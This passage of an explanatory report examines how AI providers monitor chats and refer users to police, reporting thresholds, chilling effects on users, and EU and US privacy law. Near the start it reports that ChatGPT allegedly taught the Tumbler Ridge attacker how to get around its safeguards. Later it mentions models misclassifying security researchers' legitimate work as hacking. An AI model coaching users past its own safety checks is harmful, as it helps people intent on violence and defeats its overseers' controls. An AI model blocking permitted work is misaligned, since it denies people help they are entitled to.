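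British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province alleged that the company had failed to warn the police and had never delivered the safety reforms it promised afterward, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has yet tested those claims.

The same month, an American journalist revealed some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

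British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. The documents could help show what OpenAI's staff knew when they banned the account.

Another lawsuit accuses OpenAI of ignoring a more specific danger. A woman identified as Jane Doe says that OpenAI flagged her stalker's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it. Staff reviewed the account the next day, and it allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI neither warned those people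 nor suspended his access. If this is true, the reviewers had names, so the threat was not too vague to act on, and OpenAI could have warned the people on the list even if it doubted that the police would act.

### The published thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish general rules on when they may give information to the authorities. Anthropic has at least three versions of its rules, in its privacy policy, its report on government requests and a support page. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the first two, and Dellinger quotes the third.

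| Document | What has to be at risk | Must the danger be imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement quoted by Futurism | Serious physical harm to others | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2026 safety policy | Serious harm to others, with a credible risk | Yes |
| Anthropic's privacy policy, from September 2026 | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated |
| Anthropic's support page on government requests | Physical harm or death, which quick disclosure may avert | Yes |
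| Anthropic's report on government requests | Death or serious physical injury | Not stated |

The Anthropic documents differ partly because they have different purposes. The last two rows mainly cover what the company does when a government asks for data, while the privacy policy is broader. But the differences matter to users, because someone who talks about burning down an empty warehouse next month could meet the privacy policy's test but not the other two.

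Even the broadest rule permits Anthropic to disclose something in certain cases without specifying when it will. Brinsa's main complaint is that the policies don't state who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that staff review but don't report. A provider could describe these steps without revealing to misusers which phrases its classifiers flag.

The published numbers don't show how often Anthropic reports users to the police. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists zero emergency requests from law enforcement, but leaves out cases that Anthropic reports on its own initiative, which appear to include all three of the Claude cases above. *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) counts the Florida case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count covers only cases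 that became public, so the true number could be much higher.

A user who loses an account can appeal to have it restored, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit, and a person who doesn't know about a police referral cannot dispute it. Telling users in advance would be dangerous if they were planning an attack, but notifying them after the police had closed the case would avoid most of that danger and let them correct a mistaken record.

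### Why the cases give no success rate

In August 2026, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he repeatedly gave ChatGPT detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. The report led to his arrest, according to *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry describes this as having "plausibly prevented harm," which is fair because people who describe a murder in detail are surely more dangerous than average, but some of them would never carry it out.

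When a company reports a user to the police and nobody gets hurt, it is hard to tell whether the report prevented harm or was a false alarm. No charges were filed in San Francisco and the search in South Korea found nothing, which makes the two men look less dangerous but doesn't prove that either was harmless.

The Tumbler Ridge case has the opposite problem, because people examined the attacker's banned account because of the shooting. If OpenAI had banned 1,000 other people for similar messages and none of them had attacked anyone, nobody would have written about them. The attacker's account would still have deserved attention, but reviewers in 2025 would have had to pick it out from a thousand similar ones.

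The cases are better evidence about procedure than about how many lives referrals save. They show that a threat typed to a chatbot can lead to an arrest within days, that a company can ban a user without telling the police, and that the police may have to act without seeing the messages. To estimate the number of lives saved, researchers would need to know what happened to everyone whose threats reviewers read, including those the company decided not to report.

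### Where to set the threshold

The case for a low threshold is that a murder is so much worse than a mistaken police visit that many mistakes may be worth accepting. Let p be the chance that a reported person would really attack, q the chance that the police stop a real attacker they hear about, H the harm of an attack, and C the harm of a visit to someone harmless. Reporting does more good than harm when

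**p × q × H > (1 − p) × C**

If a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, then reporting is worthwhile when at least about 1 in 500 of the people reported would otherwise kill someone.

Real attackers may be much rarer than 1 in 500, which would weaken the apparent case for reporting nearly every threat. If 10,000 users wrote something threatening in a month and five of them would go on to kill, the rate would be 1 in 2,000.

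| Policy | People reported | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only the most credible threats | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Report every threat | 10,000 | 5 | 9,995 |

Under the strict policy, 1 in 50 reports concerns a real attacker, so the policy easily passes the test. The broad policy adds 9,900 reports and finds three more attackers, or 1 for every 3,300 extra reports, so the extra reports fail the test.

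If the attacks are mass shootings and each attacker would kill eight people, as at Tumbler Ridge, the break-even point falls to about 1 in 4,000, and the broad policy now passes. But it also sends the police 100 times as many reports. If the extra work meant they stopped only 5 percent of attackers instead of half, the break-even point would rise to about 1 in 400 and the extra reports would fail again. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

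Mistaken police visits could also be worse than the calculation assumes. Officers who expect a gunman may arrive with guns drawn, and the person inside may be frightened or mentally ill. Futurism also describes the risk of swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes violent threats so that armed police go to the victim's home. People can open AI accounts under false names, so a provider that reports threats quickly and checks identities poorly would give swatters a new method.

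The formula also leaves out everyone who is never reported. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they are desperate and have nobody else to tell. If they expect the police to come, some will stop talking. The model then cannot calm them down or suggest where to get help, and the provider cannot notice the few who are dangerous.

This makes referrals unlike most of the monitoring described so far. The sheriff in the Florida case told the public that "you are never truly anonymous," which may well deter people from typing threats to Claude. But the aim is to deter shootings, and someone who plans one silently, or with an open-weight model at home, is harder to stop. Referrals work best on people who don't know or don't care that someone may read what they write.

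Providers also have more to lose from failing to report a threat than from a false alarm, which mostly harms the person the police visit. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that companies face significant liability if they fail to report a threat and a crime follows. He expected that as AI companies became more hated, they would face more pressure to report people who shouldn't be reported. After Tumbler Ridge and the lawsuits that followed, companies left to decide for themselves will probably report too many people.

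OpenAI's test requires a threat to be both imminent and credible, but the two requirements don't have to be equally strict. If OpenAI stayed silent in 2025 because it saw no imminent threat, there is a strong case for relaxing that requirement. A specific, credible plan for an attack months away is still worth reporting, and the police would have time to make inquiries or send someone trained in mental health instead of rushing armed officers to the house. Relaxing the credibility requirement would be harder to justify, because it separates people with plans from the much larger number who are joking, angry or treating the chatbot as a private diary.

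## How ordinary users and business customers respond to monitoring

People who fear that someone may read or report their conversations with a chatbot can stop using it, avoid certain subjects or carry on as before. The best measurements of such reactions come from outside AI, in studies of how people responded to Edward Snowden's leaks. On June 6, 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The surveillance was already years old, so the studies measure reactions to learning about it.

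### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the 2013 Snowden leaks about US government surveillance. Penney chose 48 English-language articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, based on a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterward.

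That comparison could mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. Views immediately dropped by about a third of May's total. One article, on the Palestinian group Hamas, strongly affected the results because its readership rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the immediate drop was 24 percent.

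Leaving out the Hamas article also changed the long-term result. With it included, views went on rising after the initial drop. Without it, they switched from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000. Penney had a good reason to exclude the article, since its huge spike in the second-to-last month pulls the trend line upward. But the evidence for a lasting chilling effect, unlike that for an immediate one, depends on excluding it.

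The immediate effect was probably smaller than 24 percent. Overall views of English Wikipedia fell by 15 percent in the same month, so the general decline leaves about 10 percentage points of the drop in terrorism article views unexplained. Students may account for some of that, if they read about terrorism mainly for coursework and stopped for the summer. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks. Penney compared the terrorism articles with articles on less sensitive security topics, but could not have a true control group because online surveillance potentially affects everyone.

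Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3 and fits a modest effect better than a large one, though Penney considered it noteworthy.

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a fall of similar size in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the same government department's list, a list of embarrassing subjects and, for comparison, Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 people each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

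Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 percent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. An earlier version of the study put the American decline in government-sensitive searches at about 5 percent, according to Tucker's summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change as small but definite, and called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration."

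Google Trends, the source of these percentages, scores each term's popularity from 0 to 100 relative to all searches, so the percentages do not translate into a number of searches. A term's score can fall because people search more for other things. IZA World of Labor also criticizes Google for describing its method poorly and not labeling different versions of it. In China and South Korea, few people used Google. Marthews and Tucker checked their result using other time periods and adjusting for news coverage. Marthews runs a privacy advocacy group, which might raise suspicions of bias, but Tucker had expected to find no effect.

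Preibusch (2015) found much less change in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. Interest in privacy rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level or fell below it, even though news coverage continued. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose 23 percent but were back to normal by the second week. Use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by at most 10 percent, or 15,000 people, and only for a few weeks. The number of Tor users quadrupled in September 2013, but Preibusch attributed this to cybercriminals misusing the network.

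The three studies are compatible because they measured different things. Preibusch mostly counted people who made the effort to look for privacy information or tools, while Penney, and Marthews and Tucker, counted people who did not look something up, which takes no effort. Someone can lose interest in the NSA within a week and still hesitate to search for "dirty bomb." AI users might likewise avoid a subject without changing their privacy settings or switching to another service.

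It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger among chatbot users. A long conversation reveals more about them than a search term does, so they have more reason to be careful. But losing an account is much milder than facing a terrorism investigation.

### What chatbot users know about monitoring

Many users may not know enough about monitoring to react to it. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that only 25 percent of the nearly 2,000 American adults surveyed knew that law enforcement can obtain AI chats with a subpoena. Forty-three percent knew none of the six basic facts in the survey about how companies store, review and disclose chats. Among AI users, 32 percent had told a chatbot something they kept from a trusted person, such as a close friend, parent or doctor.

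DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot, so it benefits when people worry about other chatbots. The survey came out before the Florida arrest in September 2026, which may have made more people aware that companies read some chats. Still, low awareness would help explain why people confide so much in chatbots. Similarly, the minibus drivers in Georgia who had not heard about the observers did not change their behavior.

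But many people who do expect to lose their privacy also keep using chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Most (82 percent) considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35 percent their finances and 13 percent legal matters. The survey could not show how much more they would have said if they had trusted ChatGPT.

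Tran and colleagues also tested what makes sharing more acceptable. Each person judged 30 invented scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the conversations, for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made people more comfortable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, although recipients ranged from hospitals to insurers and purposes from advertising to fighting terrorism.

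If people feel the same way about a provider's own monitoring, telling them that it prevents crime may not reassure them much. Asking for consent and removing names could work better, but a provider can't ban a misuser without knowing which account to close. The comparison is loose because the scenarios involved giving conversations to outsiders.

Surveys of users also leave out people who avoid chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About 51 percent never used chatbots, and 54 percent of those, or more than a quarter of all American adults, gave concern about the use of their personal information as a major reason.

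Monitoring for misuse cannot explain most of this. The question covered every use of personal information, including training and advertising, and people could give several reasons. An even larger share, 60 percent, said lack of interest was a major reason. These people would probably not start using a chatbot if it became private.

### What they withhold

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Half said they removed sensitive information from what they typed, though people may overstate how careful they are.

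*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a small study that observed what people did. Eight participants showed no sign of thinking about protecting sensitive information, and shared most of what was in their task material. The researchers then gave participants a panel that pointed out sensitive details in their messages. Four people noticed or suspected that the panel had missed other details, such as a bank account number, but made no effort to protect them. The study is too small to estimate how common this behavior is, but it is a good reason not to take the British figure at face value.

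A friendly chatbot can also make people less guarded. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026), almost all interviewees reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length while grieving for their father. Most did nothing to protect their privacy, though some limited how they used the chatbot.

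Users seem more careful about subjects that could get them into legal trouble. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Some lived in states that ban abortion, others in states that allow it. Most accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, but they were much warier of asking about abortion. They mentioned prosecution as one possible result of a privacy breach.

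This resembles Marthews and Tucker's finding that searches in the United States fell mainly for terms that could get the user in trouble with the government. Interviews with 18 people cannot show how many others hold back. Kaleva and colleagues also recruited only people who had already asked a chatbot about these subjects, so they interviewed no one who had been too afraid to try.

Careful people who don't know what would get them reported may avoid subjects that no company would report. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed exactly what facts lead it to report a user to the police, or whether it tells the user afterward. None explained whether its broad data-sharing terms or its narrower safety notices took precedence.

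A provider could easily overlook this kind of chilling effect. Suppose 2 percent of its conversations concern subjects people are afraid to discuss, and monitoring leads users to avoid a tenth of those conversations without closing their accounts. Total use would fall by only 0.2 percent.

### Where customers can go

Customers who want more privacy have several options besides an ordinary account. Each one changes who is able to notice misuse.

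| Type of access | What the provider sees | What the customer gives in return | Who can catch misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Conversations and account history | Privacy | The provider |
| Business contract with zero data retention | Each exchange as it happens, but little stored history | Responsibility for its own users | Mainly the customer |
| Verified access to a restricted model | Often more than with an ordinary account | Proof of identity and purpose | The provider and the approved organization |
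| Private processing | Depends on the design; possibly no readable text | Trust in the service or its hardware | Software built into the service, if any |
| Model on the customer's own machines | Nothing | Equipment, expertise and often some quality | The owner, or nobody |

Zero data retention suits a hospital or bank that has to protect other people's information and has staff to supervise its own employees. It does not necessarily give those employees more privacy. Employers can access workplace AI accounts, a fact included in DuckDuckGo's survey, so a nurse may avoid the provider's monitoring but still have a manager read the same conversation.

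Getting one of these contracts also depends more on a customer's bargaining power than on how sensitive its work is. A large newspaper can negotiate one for its reporters, but a freelance journalist with an ordinary subscription cannot opt out of monitoring, even though their sources may be equally vulnerable. If monitoring drives journalists away, freelancers seem more likely to leave than staff reporters.

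Verified access requires customers to give up anonymity in exchange for more capable or less restricted help. A security researcher at a well-known company may gladly accept this, because without it the model keeps misclassifying their work as hacking. The exchange is less attractive to an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them, or to someone investigating a government's spyware who doesn't want their name on file.

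Verifying customers can make a provider's monitoring more accurate. A request to break into a bank's test server is less suspicious if the provider knows that the customer tests bank security for a living. But a criminal who steals that customer's password will be trusted too, so the provider still has a reason to monitor the account.

Services that advertise private processing can work in at least two ways. They can use the sealed hardware described earlier, or an intermediary can pass each request to the model without revealing who sent it. With an intermediary, the model provider can still block a dangerous answer, but it cannot see that the same person has asked a series of suspicious questions over several weeks. The intermediary could detect such patterns only by keeping records that its customers pay it not to keep.

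When customers run a model on their own machines, the provider can't see any of their use. Tran and colleagues cite research on organizations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that have adopted open models rather than risk exposing patients' or clients' data. This is good evidence that some lawful customers choose such models for privacy, but it doesn't show that monitoring for misuse drove them away. A hospital might refuse to send patient records to any outside company, even one that promised never to look for misuse.

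An organization that runs its own model can supervise its staff if it wants to, whereas a person who runs one at home has no supervision. This hardly matters for a patient with an embarrassing question, but it leaves no company able to notice someone planning a crime.

### Who has left?

The clearest reaction to a change in monitoring came from businesses, which resisted Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The company soon relaxed it for eligible customers. Large customers can evidently change a provider's policy by complaining or using the service less, without closing their accounts, whereas an individual who dislikes a policy has little influence except by leaving.

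Neither these surveys nor the companies' totals of bans and appeals show how many customers left because of a change in monitoring, retention or identity checks. What people say they will do is a poor substitute for that count. Marthews and Tucker cite a 2013 survey in which 56 percent of the Cloud Security Alliance's members outside the United States said the PRISM leaks made them less likely to use an American cloud service. Consumers' behavior that year changed much less. Traffic to DuckDuckGo grew, but was still only 0.4 percent of Google's at the end of 2013. According to Preibusch, Facebook reported that people trusted it less but used it just as often.

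Businesses and consumers may react differently, so these figures do not prove that the cloud customers were bluffing. But they suggest that a provider should measure cancellations instead of asking customers about their plans. It could introduce a new retention rule in a few regions first and compare cancellations there with those elsewhere. It would also have to count customers who stay but move their sensitive work to another model.

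To measure what people stop saying when they know they are monitored, a provider could show a prominent notice about monitoring to a random group of users. It could then use summaries of many users' conversations, like those Clio produces, to compare how often this group and other users discuss subjects such as depression, abortion or computer security.

Researchers could also use the Florida arrest to repeat Penney's study with chatbots. If conversations about violent thoughts fell in October 2026 while other health conversations did not, news of the arrest may have had a chilling effect. A fall could also mean that fewer people were making threats as a joke, so researchers would need to separate requests for help from threats. They would also need to exclude people who asked about the arrest itself, much as Penney excluded the surge of interest in Hamas.

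### Do the safer customers stay?

Supporters of monitoring might predict that it leaves a platform with safer and more trusting customers. Critics might predict that it drives away lawful people with sensitive needs while determined misusers find ways around it.

The first prediction is partly right about safety, because some misusers leave when a provider makes misuse harder, as Zhipu's employees did. There is less support for the claim that the remaining customers trust the provider more. Tran and colleagues surveyed current ChatGPT users, who on average expected their conversations not to stay private. Many of DuckDuckGo's respondents did not know enough to make an informed judgment. Customer retention is not a measure of trust, because people can stay when they find a chatbot useful or have never heard of the monitoring.

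Support for the critics' prediction is mixed and differs by group. Patients mostly seem to keep using chatbots, though abortion is an important exception. Writers may be more sensitive to surveillance. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey in which 28 percent of responding members of PEN, an American writers' organization, said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. Worried members may have been more likely to respond, and self-censorship doesn't show that they stopped using a service. None of these studies looked separately at security researchers, who have reason to be frustrated by false positives but can sometimes resolve them by verifying their identity.

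A provider could also lose lawful users by punishing them too harshly. About a quarter of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get a chatbot to do something it had refused, often out of curiosity or for fun. If a provider treated every such attempt as serious misuse, it could ban a large share of its most active customers, nearly all of them harmless. A warning would be a better response to a first attempt.

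Some determined misusers keep using a monitored service without disguising their requests, even when an unmonitored one would probably meet their needs, so critics are also only partly right about this group.

The most likely result is that a monitored platform keeps most of its lawful customers but loses some of their most sensitive conversations. In the earlier example, 20,000 of every million conversations would concern subjects people fear discussing, and users would drop 2,000 of them. If monitoring also prevented 50 harmful conversations, 40 lawful conversations would be lost for each harmful one prevented. Monitoring could be well justified if the harmful conversations were about building biological weapons, but hard to justify if they were about writing spam.

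## What the law permits, requires and forbids

In the European Union, a provider needs a legal basis before it scans users' conversations. American law mostly leaves providers free to scan but restricts what they can pass on. Legislators in both places wrote many of these rules before chatbots became popular, so some basic questions remain open.

### European grounds for scanning conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any use of information about an identifiable person, which includes most conversations linked to an account. It recognizes six legal grounds for such use, and the table leaves out the one meant mainly for public bodies.

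| Legal ground | What it might support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Optional programs, such as donating chats to improve classifiers | A misuser can refuse or withdraw it |
| Contract | Checks without which the service could not work | Being useful is not enough |
| Legal obligation | Scans or reports that a law requires | Needs a specific EU or national law |
| Vital interests | Warning the police that someone's life is in danger | Suits an emergency, not routine scanning |
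| Legitimate interests | Most monitoring for security and misuse | Users' rights can outweigh the company's interest |

AI companies depend heavily on legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of leading developers' privacy policies, found that every company that mentioned the GDPR claimed this ground for collecting data.

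A provider that uses this ground must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that users' rights do not outweigh it. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice accepted network security as a lawful aim. It also held that a company does not need the data if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A provider would therefore struggle to justify having staff read random chats if software could find the same misuse. The answer is less clear in the earlier example, where a second model cut the number of conversations that people read from 1,095 to 190 but missed five more cases of misuse. A provider that skipped the second model could argue that using it would be less intrusive but also less effective.

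The court also considered what users reasonably expect. Many chatbot users don't know that staff may read their messages, which weakens a provider's case. A prominent notice would strengthen that case but might also make users more guarded.

In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, published *Guidelines 1/2024*, its draft advice on legitimate interests. The draft warns that some security tools analyze the content of communications on a large and intrusive scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*. That makes it harder for a provider that scans every conversation to justify its interests when they are balanced against users' rights.

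The aim must also be the company's own. EU Law Analysis (2024) explains that the draft ties a company's interests to its actual activities and separates them from wider public interests. An AI provider's business includes keeping fraudsters off its service, but not helping the police solve crimes. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay* (2023) concludes that companies cannot, in principle, rely on their own legitimate interests when they give data to the police. Requests from foreign police are especially difficult, because the board, quoted in JD Supra's *GDPR*, says users' rights would usually override a company's interest in avoiding a penalty abroad for refusing.

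A provider could still report a European user who seemed about to kill someone, because the vital interests ground covers other people's lives. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This would make some reports compulsory if a stored chat history counts as hosted content, which is unsettled.

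### Sensitive subjects and suspected crimes

The GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, politics, sexuality and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. Javadi and colleagues thought explicit consent was probably the only exception open to a provider that monitors for misuse, but noted that the provider can't tell whose consent it needs until it has examined the data.

The Facebook ruling made the dilemma worse. If a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A user who mentions a sister's depression while asking for help with a tax form has probably added such an item, and the sister has not consented. Applied strictly, this rule would make it hard to run a chatbot, but regulators have let chatbots operate. Providers therefore have to rely partly on regulators' restraint.

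Javadi and colleagues pointed out that a law explicitly requiring monitoring, with safeguards, could supply the missing exception. A vaguer law might add pressure to monitor without supplying that exception. The EU's proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material is widely known as Chat Control. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) argues that the revised proposal no longer explicitly requires scanning but still encourages broad monitoring, because companies will want to show that they comply.

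A private company may generally use data about criminal offenses only where EU or national law authorizes it. A provider that bans a user for breaking its terms can describe the violation without calling it a crime, but that description becomes harder to defend if several providers share a list of suspected fraudsters.

Business customers need legal grounds too. If a bank receives alerts about its staff's use of AI, it becomes responsible for how it uses the alerts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that employees can rarely give valid consent, because they are seldom free to refuse their employer. It also warns that even a bare hourly record of AI use builds up into a timeline of when each person works.

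### How long to keep data, and who decides on a ban

The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long chats can be stored. A company may keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, and must be able to defend the period it chooses. In the earlier example, the probability of fraud passed 50% only after the user's fourteenth question, on day 40. A pattern like this could justify keeping some history for longer than 30 days, but not keeping everyone's chats indefinitely.

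Anthropic keeps flagged text for two years and classifier scores for seven. Keeping the scores may be harder to defend under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and lets people correct mistakes. A mistaken score is difficult to correct once the text behind it is gone.

Users can also object to monitoring or ask a provider to delete their data. The provider can refuse if it has compelling reasons, so a fraudster cannot erase the evidence just by asking. But the provider has to consider each request, and refusing all of them would be risky.

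Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a Google account with years of email probably counts as a significant effect, but losing access to one chatbot may not, unless the person's livelihood depends on it. The rule may still apply if a human approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score.

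Article 22 allows some automated decisions, including those necessary for a contract, but the person must then be able to get a human to reconsider. At five minutes each, reviewing the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take staff 950,000 hours, while reviewing the 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000. Human review on appeal is therefore much more practical than reviewing every ban, provided that users know how to appeal and the reviewer can still see the evidence.

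### What the AI Act expects after release

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine these providers was due to begin a year later.

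The duties are broad principles. Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles because the risks change quickly and regulators know less than developers, though they acknowledged that detailed rules give companies more certainty. A provider can't work out from the Act how many conversations to scan or how long to keep them.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, is more specific. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to keep looking for systemic risks after they release a model, and the suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The code concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A provider can cite it as a reason to look for weapons projects, but it gives little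 support for looking for spam.

Signatories to the code have to keep records of a serious incident for at least five years, while the GDPR requires them to delete personal data that they no longer need. They can comply with both by keeping only the relevant conversations, but they may not know which those are until long after they should have deleted the rest. The AI Act does not override the GDPR, and because the code is voluntary, signing it does not create a legal obligation that would justify scanning.

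Incident reports to the AI Office do not replace police referrals, because companies usually file them after serious harm, and a referral is useful only before the harm occurs.

### European changes that are not yet law

EU law may soon become more favorable to providers. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their text would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI. Operating AI could well include monitoring for misuse. Companies would still have to weigh users' rights, and users could object whichever legal ground a company used.

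The new text would probably not solve the problem of sensitive data. The exception KIberblick describes covers sensitive details that end up in training data by accident, whereas a safety classifier deliberately examines whatever users type. Another change would help with outside reviewers, because data with the names removed would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people. Google already detaches chats from accounts before sending them out for review, but a chat's contents can still identify someone.

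The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the Council's position "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) was more positive about an early draft of that position, which had dropped the Commission's proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position is law yet. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which KIberblick expects in February 2027.

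### When American providers may hand over chats

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for email and remote computing. With some exceptions, it prohibits the companies it covers from disclosing the content of customers' communications. The table shows how it would work for AI conversations if it applies to them.

| Situation | Can the provider disclose the conversation? |
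|---|---|
| The user consents | Yes |
| The provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury | Yes, to the government, but it does not have to |
| The police have a search warrant | It must |
| The police have only a subpoena | Usually just basic account details |
| Someone suing the user sends the provider a subpoena | Generally not |

The emergency exception fits the threat against the Florida sheriff's office better than it fits a plan for an attack months away. Another exception lets a provider give the police evidence of a crime if it obtained that evidence inadvertently. A company that systematically scans for crimes would have trouble arguing that it did.

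It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. It protects services that let people send and receive communications, but a chatbot user is writing to a program, not to another person. It also protects data that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company has no authority to access the content for other purposes. A provider whose terms let it read chats to train models or investigate misuse may have given up that protection. The provider could reply that safety checks are part of the service, an argument that is more convincing for misuse monitoring than for training.

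If the Act doesn't apply, chats may have less protection than email. DuckDuckGo's survey treated as fact that the police can obtain AI chats with a subpoena. That may be right, but it depends partly on whether the Act applies, which is unsettled.

### When a private scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A provider can therefore scan its own service without a warrant and tell the police what it found. The amendment does apply if the company is acting for the government. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that it covered drug tests by private railroads, even where federal rules authorized but did not require the tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

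If a new law ordered AI providers to scan every conversation for threats, defendants could argue that each scan was an unlawful government search. The law might then uncover more plots but make them harder to prosecute. Congress avoided this problem for child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report the material they find, but states that they do not have to look for it.

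Whether investigators need a warrant can also depend on whether a person at the company looked at the material first. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have accepted similar searches without a warrant.

An AI classifier's flag is much less certain than a match with a known file, so the argument for requiring a warrant seems stronger. A provider that has a reviewer read the flagged messages and sends the police only those is in a safer legal position than one that sends a whole account history that no one has read.

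### What the states add

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. Both laws mainly concern catastrophic risks from the models, and neither requires a company to report every user who makes a threat.

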